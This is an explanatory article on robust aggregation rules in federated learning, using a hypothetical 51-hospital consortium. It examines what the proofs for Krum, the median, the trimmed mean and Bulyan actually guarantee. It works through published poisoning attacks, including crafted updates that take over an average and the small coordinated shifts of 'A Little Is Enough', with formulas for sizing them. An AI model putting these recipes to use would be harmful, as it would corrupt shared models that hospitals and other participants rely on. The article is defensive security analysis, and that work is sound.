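# Attacks on provably robust federated aggregation and what they mean for security claims

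## What is a robust aggregation rule, and what security claim is built on it?

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with their owners. A central server sends the current model to a set of clients, such as phones, companies or hospitals. Each client uses its own records to compute a change to the model, called an update, and sends back only that update. This is useful for hospitals. Malkani (2026) explains in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that a single hospital rarely has enough patients to train a good diagnostic model alone, and that data-protection rules stop hospitals from pooling the raw records.

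The server never sees the data, so it cannot check whether an update came from an honest computation. In 2017 and 2018, computer scientists proposed several rules for combining updates, with mathematical proofs that a minority of hostile clients, however clever, could not wreck the training. Between 2018 and 2020, other researchers (and in one case the same ones) published attacks that got past these rules with no more hostile clients than the proofs allowed. Anyone who now wants to argue that a federated system is secure has to know how much of the guarantee still holds.

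### One round of training

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the process in its simplest form. The model is a long list of numbers, the parameter vector $x_t$, where $t$ counts the rounds. At the start of a round the server broadcasts $x_t$ to all $n$ clients. Client $i$ draws a sample of its own data and computes a gradient $V_i$, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, as far as that sample can tell. The server then applies an aggregation rule $F$, a function that turns the $n$ updates into one, and takes a step of size $\gamma_t$ the opposite way:

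$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(V_1, \ldots, V_n)$$

Then the next round begins. In many systems, the clients train locally for a while and send back new model weights instead of a gradient, but the server still has to combine $n$ vectors into one.

The usual choice for $F$ is the arithmetic mean, called FedAvg. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) describes it as the original rule and still the most widely deployed.

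A Byzantine client may send any vector. The term comes from distributed computing, where it covers any arbitrary failure, from a broken disk to sabotage. The proofs assume the worst case, in which Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, see every honest update before sending their own, and work together.

### Why the average fails

One such client is enough to take over an average. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, $F = \lambda_1 V_1 + \cdots + \lambda_n V_n$, which includes the plain mean and the mean weighted by each client's amount of data. Suppose client $n$ is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector $U$. It solves the equation for its own update:

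$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i$$

Put this back into the sum and the honest updates cancel, leaving exactly $U$.

If a model has a single parameter and five honest clients send updates of 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8, the mean update is 5. A sixth client that wants the mean to be −5 sends 6 × (−5) − 25 = −55, and the server changes the parameter by the same amount in the opposite direction. A client that could not see the other updates could not set the mean so precisely, but it could still do great damage by sending a very large value.

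Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can also break an obvious repair, which is to pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. The point with the smallest sum of squared distances to a set of points is always their mean, so one attacker sends an extreme value that moves the mean far from the honest updates, and the other sends that mean. With the same five honest numbers, if the first attacker sends −205 and the second sends −30, the mean of all seven is −30, so the server picks −30.

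### Four robust rules

From here on, a robust rule is an aggregation rule with a proven limit on the influence of a minority of Byzantine clients. The rule must also stay useful, because limiting influence alone is easy. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a server which always outputs zero is perfectly immune to attack but learns nothing. Below, $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients the server prepares for, and $V_i[k]$ is the $k$-th number in client $i$'s update.

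The **coordinate-wise median** treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value:

$$F[k] = \mathrm{median}\{V_1[k], \ldots, V_n[k]\}$$

The resulting vector need not match any client's update, since the middle value may come from a different client at every coordinate.

The **trimmed mean** also goes parameter by parameter. It throws away the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest, a set here called $U_k$:

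$$F[k] = \frac{1}{n-2f} \sum_{i \in U_k} V_i[k]$$

Yin and colleagues analyse this version of the trimmed mean. Other papers use the name for rules that keep the values nearest the median, so a proof for one version does not automatically apply to another.

**Krum**, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole vectors. It mends the closest-to-everyone idea by ignoring the far-away updates. Each update gets a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours only (the set $N_i$), and the server adopts the update with the lowest score:

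$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2, \qquad F = V_{i^*} \ \text{ where } \ i^* = \arg\min_i s(i)$$

Everything the other clients sent in that round goes to waste. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates to recover some of it.

**Bulyan** combines the two approaches. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, designed it because a distance between two long vectors does not reveal whether they differ a little everywhere or enormously in one place. Bulyan runs Krum, moves the winner into a selection set, runs Krum again on the remainder, and continues until the set holds $n-2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the $n-4f$ selected values that lie nearest the median of the selected values:

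$$F[k] = \frac{1}{n-4f} \sum_{V \in M_k} V[k]$$

Here $M_k$ is the set of those nearest updates. If Krum selects a vector with one extreme coordinate, the second step should discard that coordinate.

We can apply the first three rules to the small example with seven clients, two of them Byzantine. The five honest clients send 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8 as before, and the Byzantine clients send −20 and −40, which brings the plain average to −5. Sorted, the values are −40, −20, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8. The median is 3. The trimmed mean drops two values from each end and averages 1, 3 and 6, which gives 3.33. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours, and returns the update with the lowest score. For the update 6, the neighbours are 7, 8 and 3, at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, so its score is 14. The next lowest score is 18, for the update 7, while −20 scores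 1,370. Krum therefore returns 6.

All three results lie among the honest values and have the right sign. The attackers still had some effect. The median of the honest values alone is 6, and adding the two hostile values lowers it to 3.

| Rule | Result on the seven numbers | Clients needed to tolerate $f$ | Most it tolerates among 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −5 | no number is enough | 0 |
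| Coordinate-wise median | 3 | $2f+1$ | 25 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.33 | $2f+1$ | 25 |
| Krum | 6 | $2f+3$ | 24 |
| Bulyan | needs 11 clients when $f=2$ | $4f+3$ | 12 |

Papers sometimes state these limits loosely. In the attack paper *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) credit Krum with tolerating anything short of half the clients. That would be 25 of 51, one more than its original proof covers. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) have since proved robustness up to that point in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, for a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour. For the median, the proven limit is lower than the 25 that the one-dimensional case suggests, because the formal condition of Yin and colleagues subtracts further terms from one half. These terms grow with the number of parameters and shrink with the number of clients.

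The rules work against crude attacks. In 2018 Yin and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 40 machines, 5% of which had deliberately wrong labels. Averaging reached 76.8% accuracy, the median 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%, compared with 88.0% when no machines were bad. Malkani's audit of November 2026, on real hospital data, also measured the effect of losing a hostile client's data, which the older experiments could not show. When the largest centre in a six-centre skin-lesion data set turned hostile, the rules that count clients equally lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because that centre's honest data were gone, and a further 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack itself.

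### Fifty-one hospitals

In a hypothetical consortium, 51 hospitals train a shared diagnostic model. Every hospital takes part in every round, every update counts equally, and an attacker may have compromised up to 12 hospitals (23.5%). These numbers come from the experiments of Baruch and colleagues. Twelve is the most compromised participants that Bulyan allows among 51, since 51 = 4 × 12 + 3, and it is well below the limits of the other three rules.

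Bulyan's proof covers at most 12 compromised hospitals out of the consortium's 51, and at that limit it has very little margin. The server first selects 51 − 2 × 12 = 27 updates. All 12 hostile ones may be among them, which leaves an honest majority of 15. For each parameter, the server then averages only three of the original 51 values.

Fifty-one members is also large for a medical collaboration, which Malkani says typically has three to six hospitals. With four hospitals, Krum cannot tolerate even one hostile member, and Bulyan's definition requires at least seven. A typical consortium is therefore too small for Bulyan's guarantee, so the example favours the defence.

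### The claim

Security teams usually meet robust aggregation as an entry in a table of controls. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls*, a practice guide for government projects, has a row for malicious or low-quality participant updates. The advice there is to monitor update statistics, consider robust aggregation, and set rules for participation. The reasoning that would justify relying on the aggregation part goes roughly like this: *the rule is proved robust, at most f clients are compromised, therefore poisoning is controlled.*

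That is a small assurance argument, the kind of structured case that developers of aircraft or medical devices submit to regulators. A claim is a statement about the system ("poisoning is controlled"), and evidence is whatever supports it, such as a proof, a test result or an audit. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the reasoning that joins them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions", where the defeater is unexpected turbulence higher up.

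The claim about poisoning has four parts, and a theorem supplies only one of them. When the claim is written as one sentence, the theorem seems to support all of it.

The hospitals have to assume that attackers have compromised no more than 12 of them. They can't prove this mathematically, so they have to base the number on ordinary security work, which covers who may enrol, who holds certificates, and which hospitals run the same software. If 13 of the 51 hospitals bought their client software from one vendor, a single break-in at that vendor could exceed the limit. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the server is reliable.

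Even a correct count of compromised clients can mislead, because the limit applies to the clients active in a given round, as *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out. If only 31 hospitals reported one night and all 12 compromised ones were among them, Bulyan's limit for that round would be 7. The count can also mislead when updates are weighted by data size. In the skin-lesion data, one of the six centres holds 53.4% of the training images. When Malkani weighted the updates by data size, an attack from that centre alone lowered the affected rules' scores by 16.1 to 25.1 points, although most of the rules permit one hostile client in six by headcount.

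Every rule above relies on spotting unusual updates, which makes sense only if honest updates resemble one another. The proof for Krum assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, centred on the true gradient, with a spread that is small compared with the gradient's length. Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and size. In the skin-lesion data, the smallest centre holds 1.9% of the images, and several centres have no examples of some rare lesions. The consortium would have to measure whether 51 real hospitals meet such a condition, which is easy to leave out of a security file because it concerns the honest members.

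"Proved robust" can refer to several different properties. For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues prove roughly that the output points, on average, in the same general direction as the true gradient. Yin and colleagues bound how far the trained model ends up from the best one, under conditions on the shape of the error function. Bareilles and colleagues describe the field's later move to a definition that compares the output's distance from the honest average with the spread of the honest updates. Readers need to know which property the consortium is relying on. The proof must also cover the rule the consortium actually runs. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but it was only in February 2026 that Bareilles and colleagues published the first proof they knew of for Multi-Krum. Until then, anyone who deployed Multi-Krum and cited the Krum theorem was citing a proof about a different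 rule.

The theorems are about vectors: their angles, their distances and the point where training settles. The hospitals use "controlled" to mean that the model diagnoses about as well as it would have without the attack, and that nobody has planted an error in it for a particular kind of patient. No proof covers the step from the theorems to this meaning, although the hospitals' claim connects them with "therefore". The paper that introduced Bulyan attacked this gap in the earlier rules. El Mhamdi and colleagues said explicitly that they did not contradict the existing proofs of convergence. Training still converged under their attack, as proved, but the resulting model was useless.

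## What do the proofs promise, and under which conditions?

"Converge" has a narrow technical meaning in these theorems, which hold only under two kinds of conditions. Attacker assumptions limit the attacker, mainly by capping the number of Byzantine clients. Honest-data conditions apply to the updates from honest clients. The consortium easily meets Krum's limit on attackers, but the honest-data conditions are much harder to meet.

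### Krum's guarantee for a single round

Blanchard and colleagues start by defining what a safe rule must achieve. In a given round, let $g$ be the true gradient. The honest updates are independent random vectors, all with the same distribution as a vector $G$ whose mean is $g$. The $f$ Byzantine updates can be anything, and can depend on the honest ones. An aggregation rule $F$ is *$(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient*, for some angle $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 90 degrees, if its output meets two requirements. The first is

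$$\langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g \rangle \;\geq\; (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\lVert g \rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The left-hand side is the inner product of the expected output with the true gradient. It is positive when the two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. The server steps opposite to the output, so a positive value means that a small step lowers the model's error on average. The average is over the random draw of data, so any single round's output may still point the wrong way.

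The second requirement limits the output's size. For $r = 2, 3, 4$, the expected value of $\lVert F \rVert^r$ must not exceed some linear combination of products $\mathbb{E}\lVert G \rVert^{r_1} \cdots \mathbb{E}\lVert G \rVert^{r_k}$ whose exponents add up to $r$. Without this limit, a rule's output could point in a good direction on average but occasionally be large enough to push the model far off course.

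The output can meet both requirements without coming from an honest client. A rule may return an attacker's vector in every round and still be resilient in this sense, as long as the vector is good enough on average.

Blanchard and colleagues then prove, as their Proposition 1, that Krum is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient if

$$2f + 2 < n \qquad \text{and} \qquad \eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

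where

$$\eta(n,f)^2 = 2h + 2f \cdot \frac{(h-2) + f(h-1)}{h-f-2}$$

Here $h = n - f$ is the number of honest clients, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest update per parameter. The standard deviation of the whole update is therefore $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, which is roughly the distance between a typical honest update and $g$. The second inequality is the variance condition, and it also determines the angle $\alpha$ through $\sin\alpha = \eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma / \lVert g \rVert$.

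The proof shows that Krum's expected output lies inside a ball around $g$ with radius $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. If the radius is smaller than the length of $g$, the ball does not reach the origin, so every vector in it points less than 90 degrees away from $g$. If the radius is larger, the ball also contains vectors that point more than 90 degrees away from $g$, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why the proof works

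The difficult case is when Krum picks a Byzantine update, which the attacker may have designed after seeing all the others. Krum picks the update with the lowest score, so in the consortium the chosen update would score no higher than any honest hospital's. If the honest scores are small, it must therefore lie close to its neighbours, at least 25 of which are honest.

Finally, the attackers cannot inflate the honest scores. An honest update's score is the sum of the squared distances to its 37 nearest neighbours, some of which may be Byzantine. Only 12 hospitals are Byzantine, so at least one of the 13 updates outside this neighbourhood is honest. That update is at least as far away as any of the neighbours, so no distance in the score is greater than the distance to it. The expected squared distance between two honest updates is $2d\sigma^2$, so the honest spread alone limits how far a Byzantine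 winner can be from the honest updates around it.

When Krum picks an honest update, the limit follows directly from the same $2d\sigma^2$. Blanchard and colleagues then add up the limits for all 51 hospitals whose updates Krum could have picked. This is pessimistic because Krum picks only one, though the attackers can influence which one. Even with no attackers ($f = 0$), the condition still requires a spread below 9.9% of the gradient's length. Some of its strictness therefore comes from the method of proof, not from any weakness in Krum.

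### The variance condition in the consortium

For 51 hospitals, 12 of them compromised, the formula gives

$$\eta(51, 12)^2 = 2 \cdot 39 + 24 \cdot \frac{37 + 12 \cdot 38}{25} = 551.28, \qquad \eta(51, 12) \approx 23.5$$

The standard deviation of the honest updates must therefore stay below 1/23.5, or about 4.3%, of the gradient's length. The guarantee is weak near this limit. At a standard deviation of 4%, $\alpha$ is about 70 degrees, and the expected output's component along the true gradient is only guaranteed to be at least 6% of the gradient's length. At 2%, the angle falls to 28 degrees and the guaranteed minimum rises to 53%.

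The condition tightens quickly as $f$ grows. At Krum's limit of 24 compromised hospitals, the permitted spread is 0.57%. The condition also tightens when the consortium expands with the same share of attackers, because $\eta$ grows in proportion to $n$ when $f$ does. With 24 of 102 hospitals compromised, the spread would have to stay below 2.3%, even though more participants normally make an estimate more reliable. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a better proof could reduce $\eta$.

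Hospitals can reduce the spread by computing each update from more records. Averaging over a batch of $b$ records divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{b}$. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a gradient computed from a single record, the condition becomes

$$b > \eta^2 \left(\frac{s}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)^2 \approx 551 \left(\frac{s}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)^2$$

If $s$ equals the gradient's length, each hospital needs at least 552 records per round. If $s$ is ten times the gradient's length, each needs more than 55,000, which many hospitals do not have for a given diagnosis. The requirement also rises during training, because the gradient shrinks as the model improves. Each time the gradient's length halves while $s$ stays the same, the number of records needed quadruples.

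Larger batches reduce sampling noise but not lasting differences between hospitals. Krum's theorem does not allow for such differences, because it assumes that all honest updates share one distribution. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, lists "biases in local datasets" as a cause of failure alongside software bugs and attackers. On that reading, an honest hospital with unusual patients counts towards $f$. If five honest hospitals are unusual, the consortium has to plan for 17 Byzantine clients instead of 12. Krum's permitted spread then drops to 2.7%, and 17 exceeds Bulyan's limit.

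Other rules have less demanding constants. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) proves $(\alpha, f)$-resilience for the coordinate-wise median and for the geometric median, which is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The result for the coordinate-wise median holds even if the attacker corrupts different clients at different parameters. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) lists the constants for several rules, including minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together.

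| Rule | $\eta$ for 51 clients, 12 Byzantine | Spread must stay below this share of the gradient's length | Smallest batch if $s = \lVert g \rVert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 23.5 | 4.3% | 552 |
| Bulyan | 23.5 | 4.3% | 552 |
| Geometric median | 18.0 | 5.5% | 326 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 6.2 | 16% | 40 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0.87 | 115% | 1 |

Minimum-diameter averaging is by far the most tolerant, but a direct search for the tightest group would have to compare about 159 billion sets of 39 hospitals in every round. "Machine Learning with Adversaries: Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent", which introduced Krum, rejected this approach because it required too much computation.

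The variance condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the consortium measured a spread of 10%, Krum's theorem would not apply, but Krum might still work. Guerraoui and colleagues note that nobody can check $(\alpha, f)$-resilience directly, because it depends on what the attackers send, so the variance condition is the only test available for this kind of guarantee. Whether real training runs meet the condition has to be measured.

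Privacy protection makes the test harder to pass because it adds to the spread. Hospitals may add random noise to their updates so that nobody can reconstruct a patient's record from them, and the standard method, differential privacy, sets the amount of noise by a formula. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested the combination of noise and attacks on a tiny model of 69 parameters, using minimum-diameter averaging and 11 clients, five of them Byzantine. At a batch size of 50, the model trained well under either the attacks or the privacy noise, but did noticeably worse under both. Training well under both took batches of 500, while batches of 10 were enough without noise or attacks.

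### What Yin and colleagues prove for the median and the trimmed mean

Krum's theorem is about the direction of one step. Yin and colleagues ask instead how accurate the final model can be, given a limited amount of data. In their setting each client holds $N$ records and uses all of them in every round. Let $p = f/n$ be the share of Byzantine clients, which is 0.235 for the consortium. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the errors are

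$$\text{median:} \quad \frac{p}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}} + \frac{1}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{trimmed mean:} \quad \frac{p}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

The term $1/\sqrt{nN}$ is the ordinary sampling error of $nN$ pooled records, which would remain even if every client were honest. The attackers add $p/\sqrt{N}$. With the median, hostile values can shift the middle of the sorted list by at most a share $p$ of its length, so the result stays near the middle of the honest values. The honest values roughly follow a bell curve of width $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a small shift in rank near its centre changes the result by an amount proportional to $p/\sqrt{N}$. The last term, $1/N$, arises because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. It matters little once each client has more records than there are clients.

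With 10,000 records per hospital, the three terms are 0.0024, 0.0014 and 0.0001, so the first term, which comes from the attackers, is the largest. Recruiting more hospitals would shrink the second term but not the first, unless the new hospitals were less likely to be compromised. Yin and colleagues show that no aggregation rule can avoid the first two terms. In the simple task of estimating the mean of a normal distribution, every algorithm must sometimes make an error of at least the order of $p/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{nN}$.

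These results assume that all records at all honest clients are independent draws from one distribution, so that the hospitals differ only by chance. They also assume that the error function is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually as the parameters change, and that the parameters stay within a bounded region.

For the median, the gradient of a single record must also have bounded variance, and each of its coordinates bounded absolute skewness. The absolute skewness of a quantity $X$ with mean $\mu$ is $\mathbb{E}|X-\mu|^3$ divided by the cube of its standard deviation. The trimmed mean needs more: each coordinate must be sub-exponential, which means that for some constant $v$

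$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(X-\mu)} \leq e^{v^2\lambda^2/2} \quad \text{whenever } |\lambda| < 1/v$$

This makes extreme values exponentially rare. The server must also trim at least a share $p$ from each end, so it needs to have an upper limit on the number of attackers in advance. The median does not require choosing a trimming share.

What the theorems then guarantee depends on the shape of the error function. Let $\Delta$ be the bound on the distance between the aggregated gradient and the true one; apart from the omitted factors, it follows the rates above. If the function is strongly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point $x^*$ and a curvature of at least $\lambda$ everywhere, then after $T$ rounds

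$$\lVert x_T - x^* \rVert \leq \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{L + \lambda}\right)^{T} \lVert x_0 - x^* \rVert + \frac{2}{\lambda}\,\Delta$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the function can curve. The first term fades as training goes on. The second never does, and it is large when the bowl is shallow. For functions that are convex but may have flat stretches, Yin and colleagues bound the excess error itself, by about $16\lVert x_0 - x^* \rVert\Delta$.

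A diagnostic neural network fits neither description, because its error function is non-convex, with many valleys and plateaus. For such functions the guarantee is

$$\min_{t = 0, \ldots, T} \lVert \nabla F(x_t) \rVert \leq \sqrt{2}\,\Delta$$

where $F$ now stands for the expected error over the whole population of patients. At least one of the models visited during training has a small gradient. The theorem does not identify the round, and a server without data of its own cannot easily find out.

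### What the rates leave out

A rate such as $p/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{nN}$ describes how the error changes as the number of clients and records grows, but it omits constant factors, which can be large. In their differential-privacy paper with the 69-parameter experiment, Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, would need batches of more than 5,000 records. This figure is just the square root of the number of parameters. Including the constants from their inequality raises the minimum batch size to about 47,000 records for minimum-diameter averaging and 1.3 million for Krum, with 12 Byzantine clients out of 51 and a fairly weak privacy setting ($\varepsilon$ just under 1 and $\delta$ of one in a million).

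The rates of Yin and colleagues also leave out $d$, the number of parameters, as they say themselves. Their full theorems include it. For the median, the share of Byzantine clients must satisfy

$$p + \sqrt{\frac{d \,\log(1 + nN\hat{L}D)}{n(1-p)}} + 0.4748\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{N}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2} - \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, where $S$ is the bound on skewness, $D$ is the diameter of the parameter region and $\hat{L}$ measures smoothness. In the consortium $p$ uses up 0.235 of the available 0.5. Even with no skewness at all, $d \log(1 + nN\hat{L}D)$ would have to be below 2.7. With 10,000 records per hospital and $\hat{L}D = 1$, the logarithm alone is about 13, so the condition fails for a model with a single parameter. A model with a million parameters would need more than 500 million hospitals.

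The median also works in some cases that this theorem does not cover. Yin and colleagues used 40 machines to train a digit classifier with thousands of parameters, far too many to meet the theorem's condition, and the median still recovered most of the lost accuracy. But this is experimental evidence from a test against machines with wrong labels, and it does not provide the theorem's guarantee against every possible attacker.

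The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such entry requirement, and 12 compromised hospitals out of 51 are within its limit. There the number of parameters appears in the result instead:

$$\Delta' \approx \frac{d\,v}{\epsilon\sqrt{N}}\left(3\sqrt{2}\,\beta + \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\log(1 + nN\hat{L}D)}$$

where $\beta$ is the share trimmed from each end and $\epsilon = \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta$. For a million parameters, $\beta = 12/51$ and the same assumptions about the data, the bound on the gradient's error comes to about 175,000$v$. A gradient with every coordinate as large as $v$ would have a length of only 1,000$v$. The theorem is true in this case, but a bound 175 times as long as the gradient gives the hospitals no information about the direction of a step.

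### What "converge" means

Blanchard and colleagues extend Krum's one-round result to the whole of training. Their Proposition 2 shows that the true gradients $\nabla Q(x_t)$, where $Q$ is the model's expected error, tend to zero with probability one. It requires the step sizes to sum to infinity and their squares to have a finite sum, which rules out a constant step size. The error function must slope down towards the origin at points far from it, and the variance condition must hold at every point with the same angle $\alpha$.

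This last condition is hard to meet. As training approaches a minimum, the gradient's length goes to zero, and so does 4.3% of it. The honest updates would then have to become identical, but updates from real samples of patients keep differing. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, list this vanishing variance among the assumptions often violated in practice, and use a different definition of robustness to avoid it. Guerraoui and colleagues prove that with privacy noise of a fixed size, no aggregation rule satisfies the condition everywhere.

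Blanchard and colleagues interpret their theorem more modestly, as showing that training reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ and the error surface is "almost flat". Inside that region, Byzantine clients can use the noise in the honest updates to bias the server's choice. For the consortium, this bound is 23.5 times the honest spread. Even if every hospital used 552 records per round, the bound would be about as large as the spread of a gradient computed from a single record.

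Guerraoui and colleagues turned this reading into a theorem. If the variance condition holds wherever the gradient is longer than some radius $\rho$, then

$$\min_{t \leq T} \mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla Q(x_t) \rVert^2 \leq \max\left\{\rho^2,\; O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{\sqrt{T}}\right)\right\}$$

More training reduces the second quantity but never the first.

A small gradient means that small changes to the parameters would hardly alter the model's average error. The error may still be high, because a non-convex function can also be flat on plateaus and at local minima far above its lowest point. For neural networks, therefore, none of these theorems bounds the average error or the share of patients that the model diagnoses correctly.

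The convex results come closer to what the hospitals want, because they limit the excess error. But that error is an average over all patients. If one kind of lesion appears in one record out of a thousand, a model can misdiagnose every patient who has it while its average error barely changes.

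## How can small coordinated shifts get past rules that reject outliers?

Krum's proof allows its output to differ from the true gradient by up to $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, which grows with the square root of the number of parameters, $d$. In 2018 El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that even one attacker can use this margin to ruin a model by sending updates that are about as close to the honest updates as those are to one another.

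### A large change in one parameter

Honest updates differ a little in every coordinate, so the expected squared distance between two of them is $2d\sigma^2$. For a model with a million parameters, the distance is about 1,414$\sigma$.

Suppose an attacker takes the mean of the honest updates and adds 1,000$\sigma$ to one coordinate. In the squared distance from this vector to an honest update, the honest update's noise contributes about $d\sigma^2$ and the attacker's change contributes $(1{,}000\sigma)^2$. When $d$ is a million, the change also contributes $d\sigma^2$, so the total is about $2d\sigma^2$, the same as between two honest updates. Krum compares only these totals, so it can't distinguish a large error in one parameter from ordinary noise spread over a million.

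In each round, the attacker waits for the honest updates, averages them, and adds an amount $\gamma$ to one coordinate. It estimates the largest $\gamma$ at which the rule would still select the resulting vector, and every Byzantine client sends it. El Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that the largest $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. For Krum, it also grows with the number of Byzantine clients, because identical vectors are at distance zero from each other, which lowers their scores. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates can estimate their mean from its own data.

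A large enough change pushes the model into a region that normal training rarely reaches, and the model may never leave it. In one 2018 experiment, 27 of 57 clients attacked the training of a digit classifier for the first 50 rounds and then stopped. Under Krum, the model had not recovered 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 18 attackers among 39 clients left Krum's accuracy 33% lower after 1,000 rounds. Minimum-diameter averaging withstood the attack in both tasks, but those runs were smaller, with 11 clients.

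The damage depended on the size of the training steps. With only 9 attackers among 39 clients, Krum failed on the digit data at an initial step size of 1. At an initial step size of 0.2, Krum withstood the attack, but the model learned too slowly to be useful.

### What Bulyan's bound leaves open

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan in response, because its second step discards a single extreme value. They prove that, on average, each coordinate of the output stays within a fixed multiple of $\sigma$ of any honest client's value, however many parameters the model has. In runs with 9 attackers among 39 clients, training with Bulyan worked as well as averaging only the honest updates.

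This bound applies to each coordinate separately, so it still permits an error of about $\sigma$ in every coordinate. A million errors of that size make a vector of length 1,000$\sigma$, the same length as the single-coordinate change that Bulyan was designed to stop. *SpectralKrum* (2025), which proposes a newer defence, describes this as a general weakness of coordinate-wise rules, because an attack vector can be small in every coordinate and still be long. El Mhamdi and colleagues had already described an attack that shifts every coordinate, but only against rules that measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate.

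### A small change in every parameter

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch and colleagues turned this kind of shift on Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan in 2019. In the consortium, the 12 compromised hospitals would first compute their updates honestly. For each parameter $j$, they would then work out the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of their own 12 values. All 12 would send the server the same vector, with coordinates

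$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

where $z$ is a number of around 1 that the attackers choose.

The attackers need no access to the other 39 hospitals, although the proofs cover attackers who can see everything. The mean of the attackers' own 12 values is typically off by 0.29$\sigma$, in a random direction for each parameter, which matters little beside a shift of $\sigma$ that always has the same sign. However, the method assumes that the attackers' data resemble everyone else's. A NeurIPS reviewer of Baruch and colleagues' paper asked how many clients would be representative enough, and complained that the evaluation left unclear whether the 12 attackers had used only their own data. Later papers often avoid the question by giving the attackers the honest clients' exact mean and spread, as *FedSECA* (2024) and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026)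 do.

The shift does harm because it is the same in every round, even though it is unrelated to the direction of the gradient. Over 100 rounds, a constant shift of one standard deviation ($\sigma$) adds up to 100$\sigma$ per parameter, while the noise from one honest update per round adds up to only about 10$\sigma$ because its sign changes at random. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) likewise explains the attack as a steady build-up of error by clients that pass as honest in each round. A later repair has honest clients send averages over many rounds, known as momentum. These contain less noise, which makes the shift smaller because attackers scale it to the honest noise.

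### How large can the shift be?

Baruch and colleagues derive a limit for $z$ by working out when the attackers would control the median. In their example, 24 of the 50 clients are attackers. A majority is 26, so the shifted value becomes the median if $s = 26 - 24 = 2$ honest clients have values even further out.

They assume that honest values follow a normal distribution, with cumulative distribution function $\phi$. The first version of their paper sets the limit by

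$$\phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n} = \frac{48}{50} = 0.96$$

which gives $z = 1.75$. But this fraction counts all 50 clients, and the two outlying values have to come from the 26 honest ones. Counting only those gives

$$\phi(z) < \frac{n-m-s}{n-m} = \frac{24}{26} \approx 0.923$$

where $m$ is the number of attackers, and the limit falls to about 1.43. The formula changed between the first version and the conference paper. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Baruch and colleagues wrote it out with honest clients only, and so does *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), which credits it to them.

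Baruch and colleagues overstate the odds when they say that a shift at the limit sets the median "with high probability". The shifted value sets the median if at least two honest values lie beyond it. At a shift of 1.43 standard deviations, the expected number beyond it is two, and the chance of at least two is about 60%. At 1.75 standard deviations, the chance falls to 28%. In coordinates where fewer than two honest values lie beyond the shifted one, the attackers still do well, because the median then depends on the highest honest values.

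| Clients | Attackers | Honest values needed further out | Limit on $z$, first version | Limit on $z$, honest clients only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
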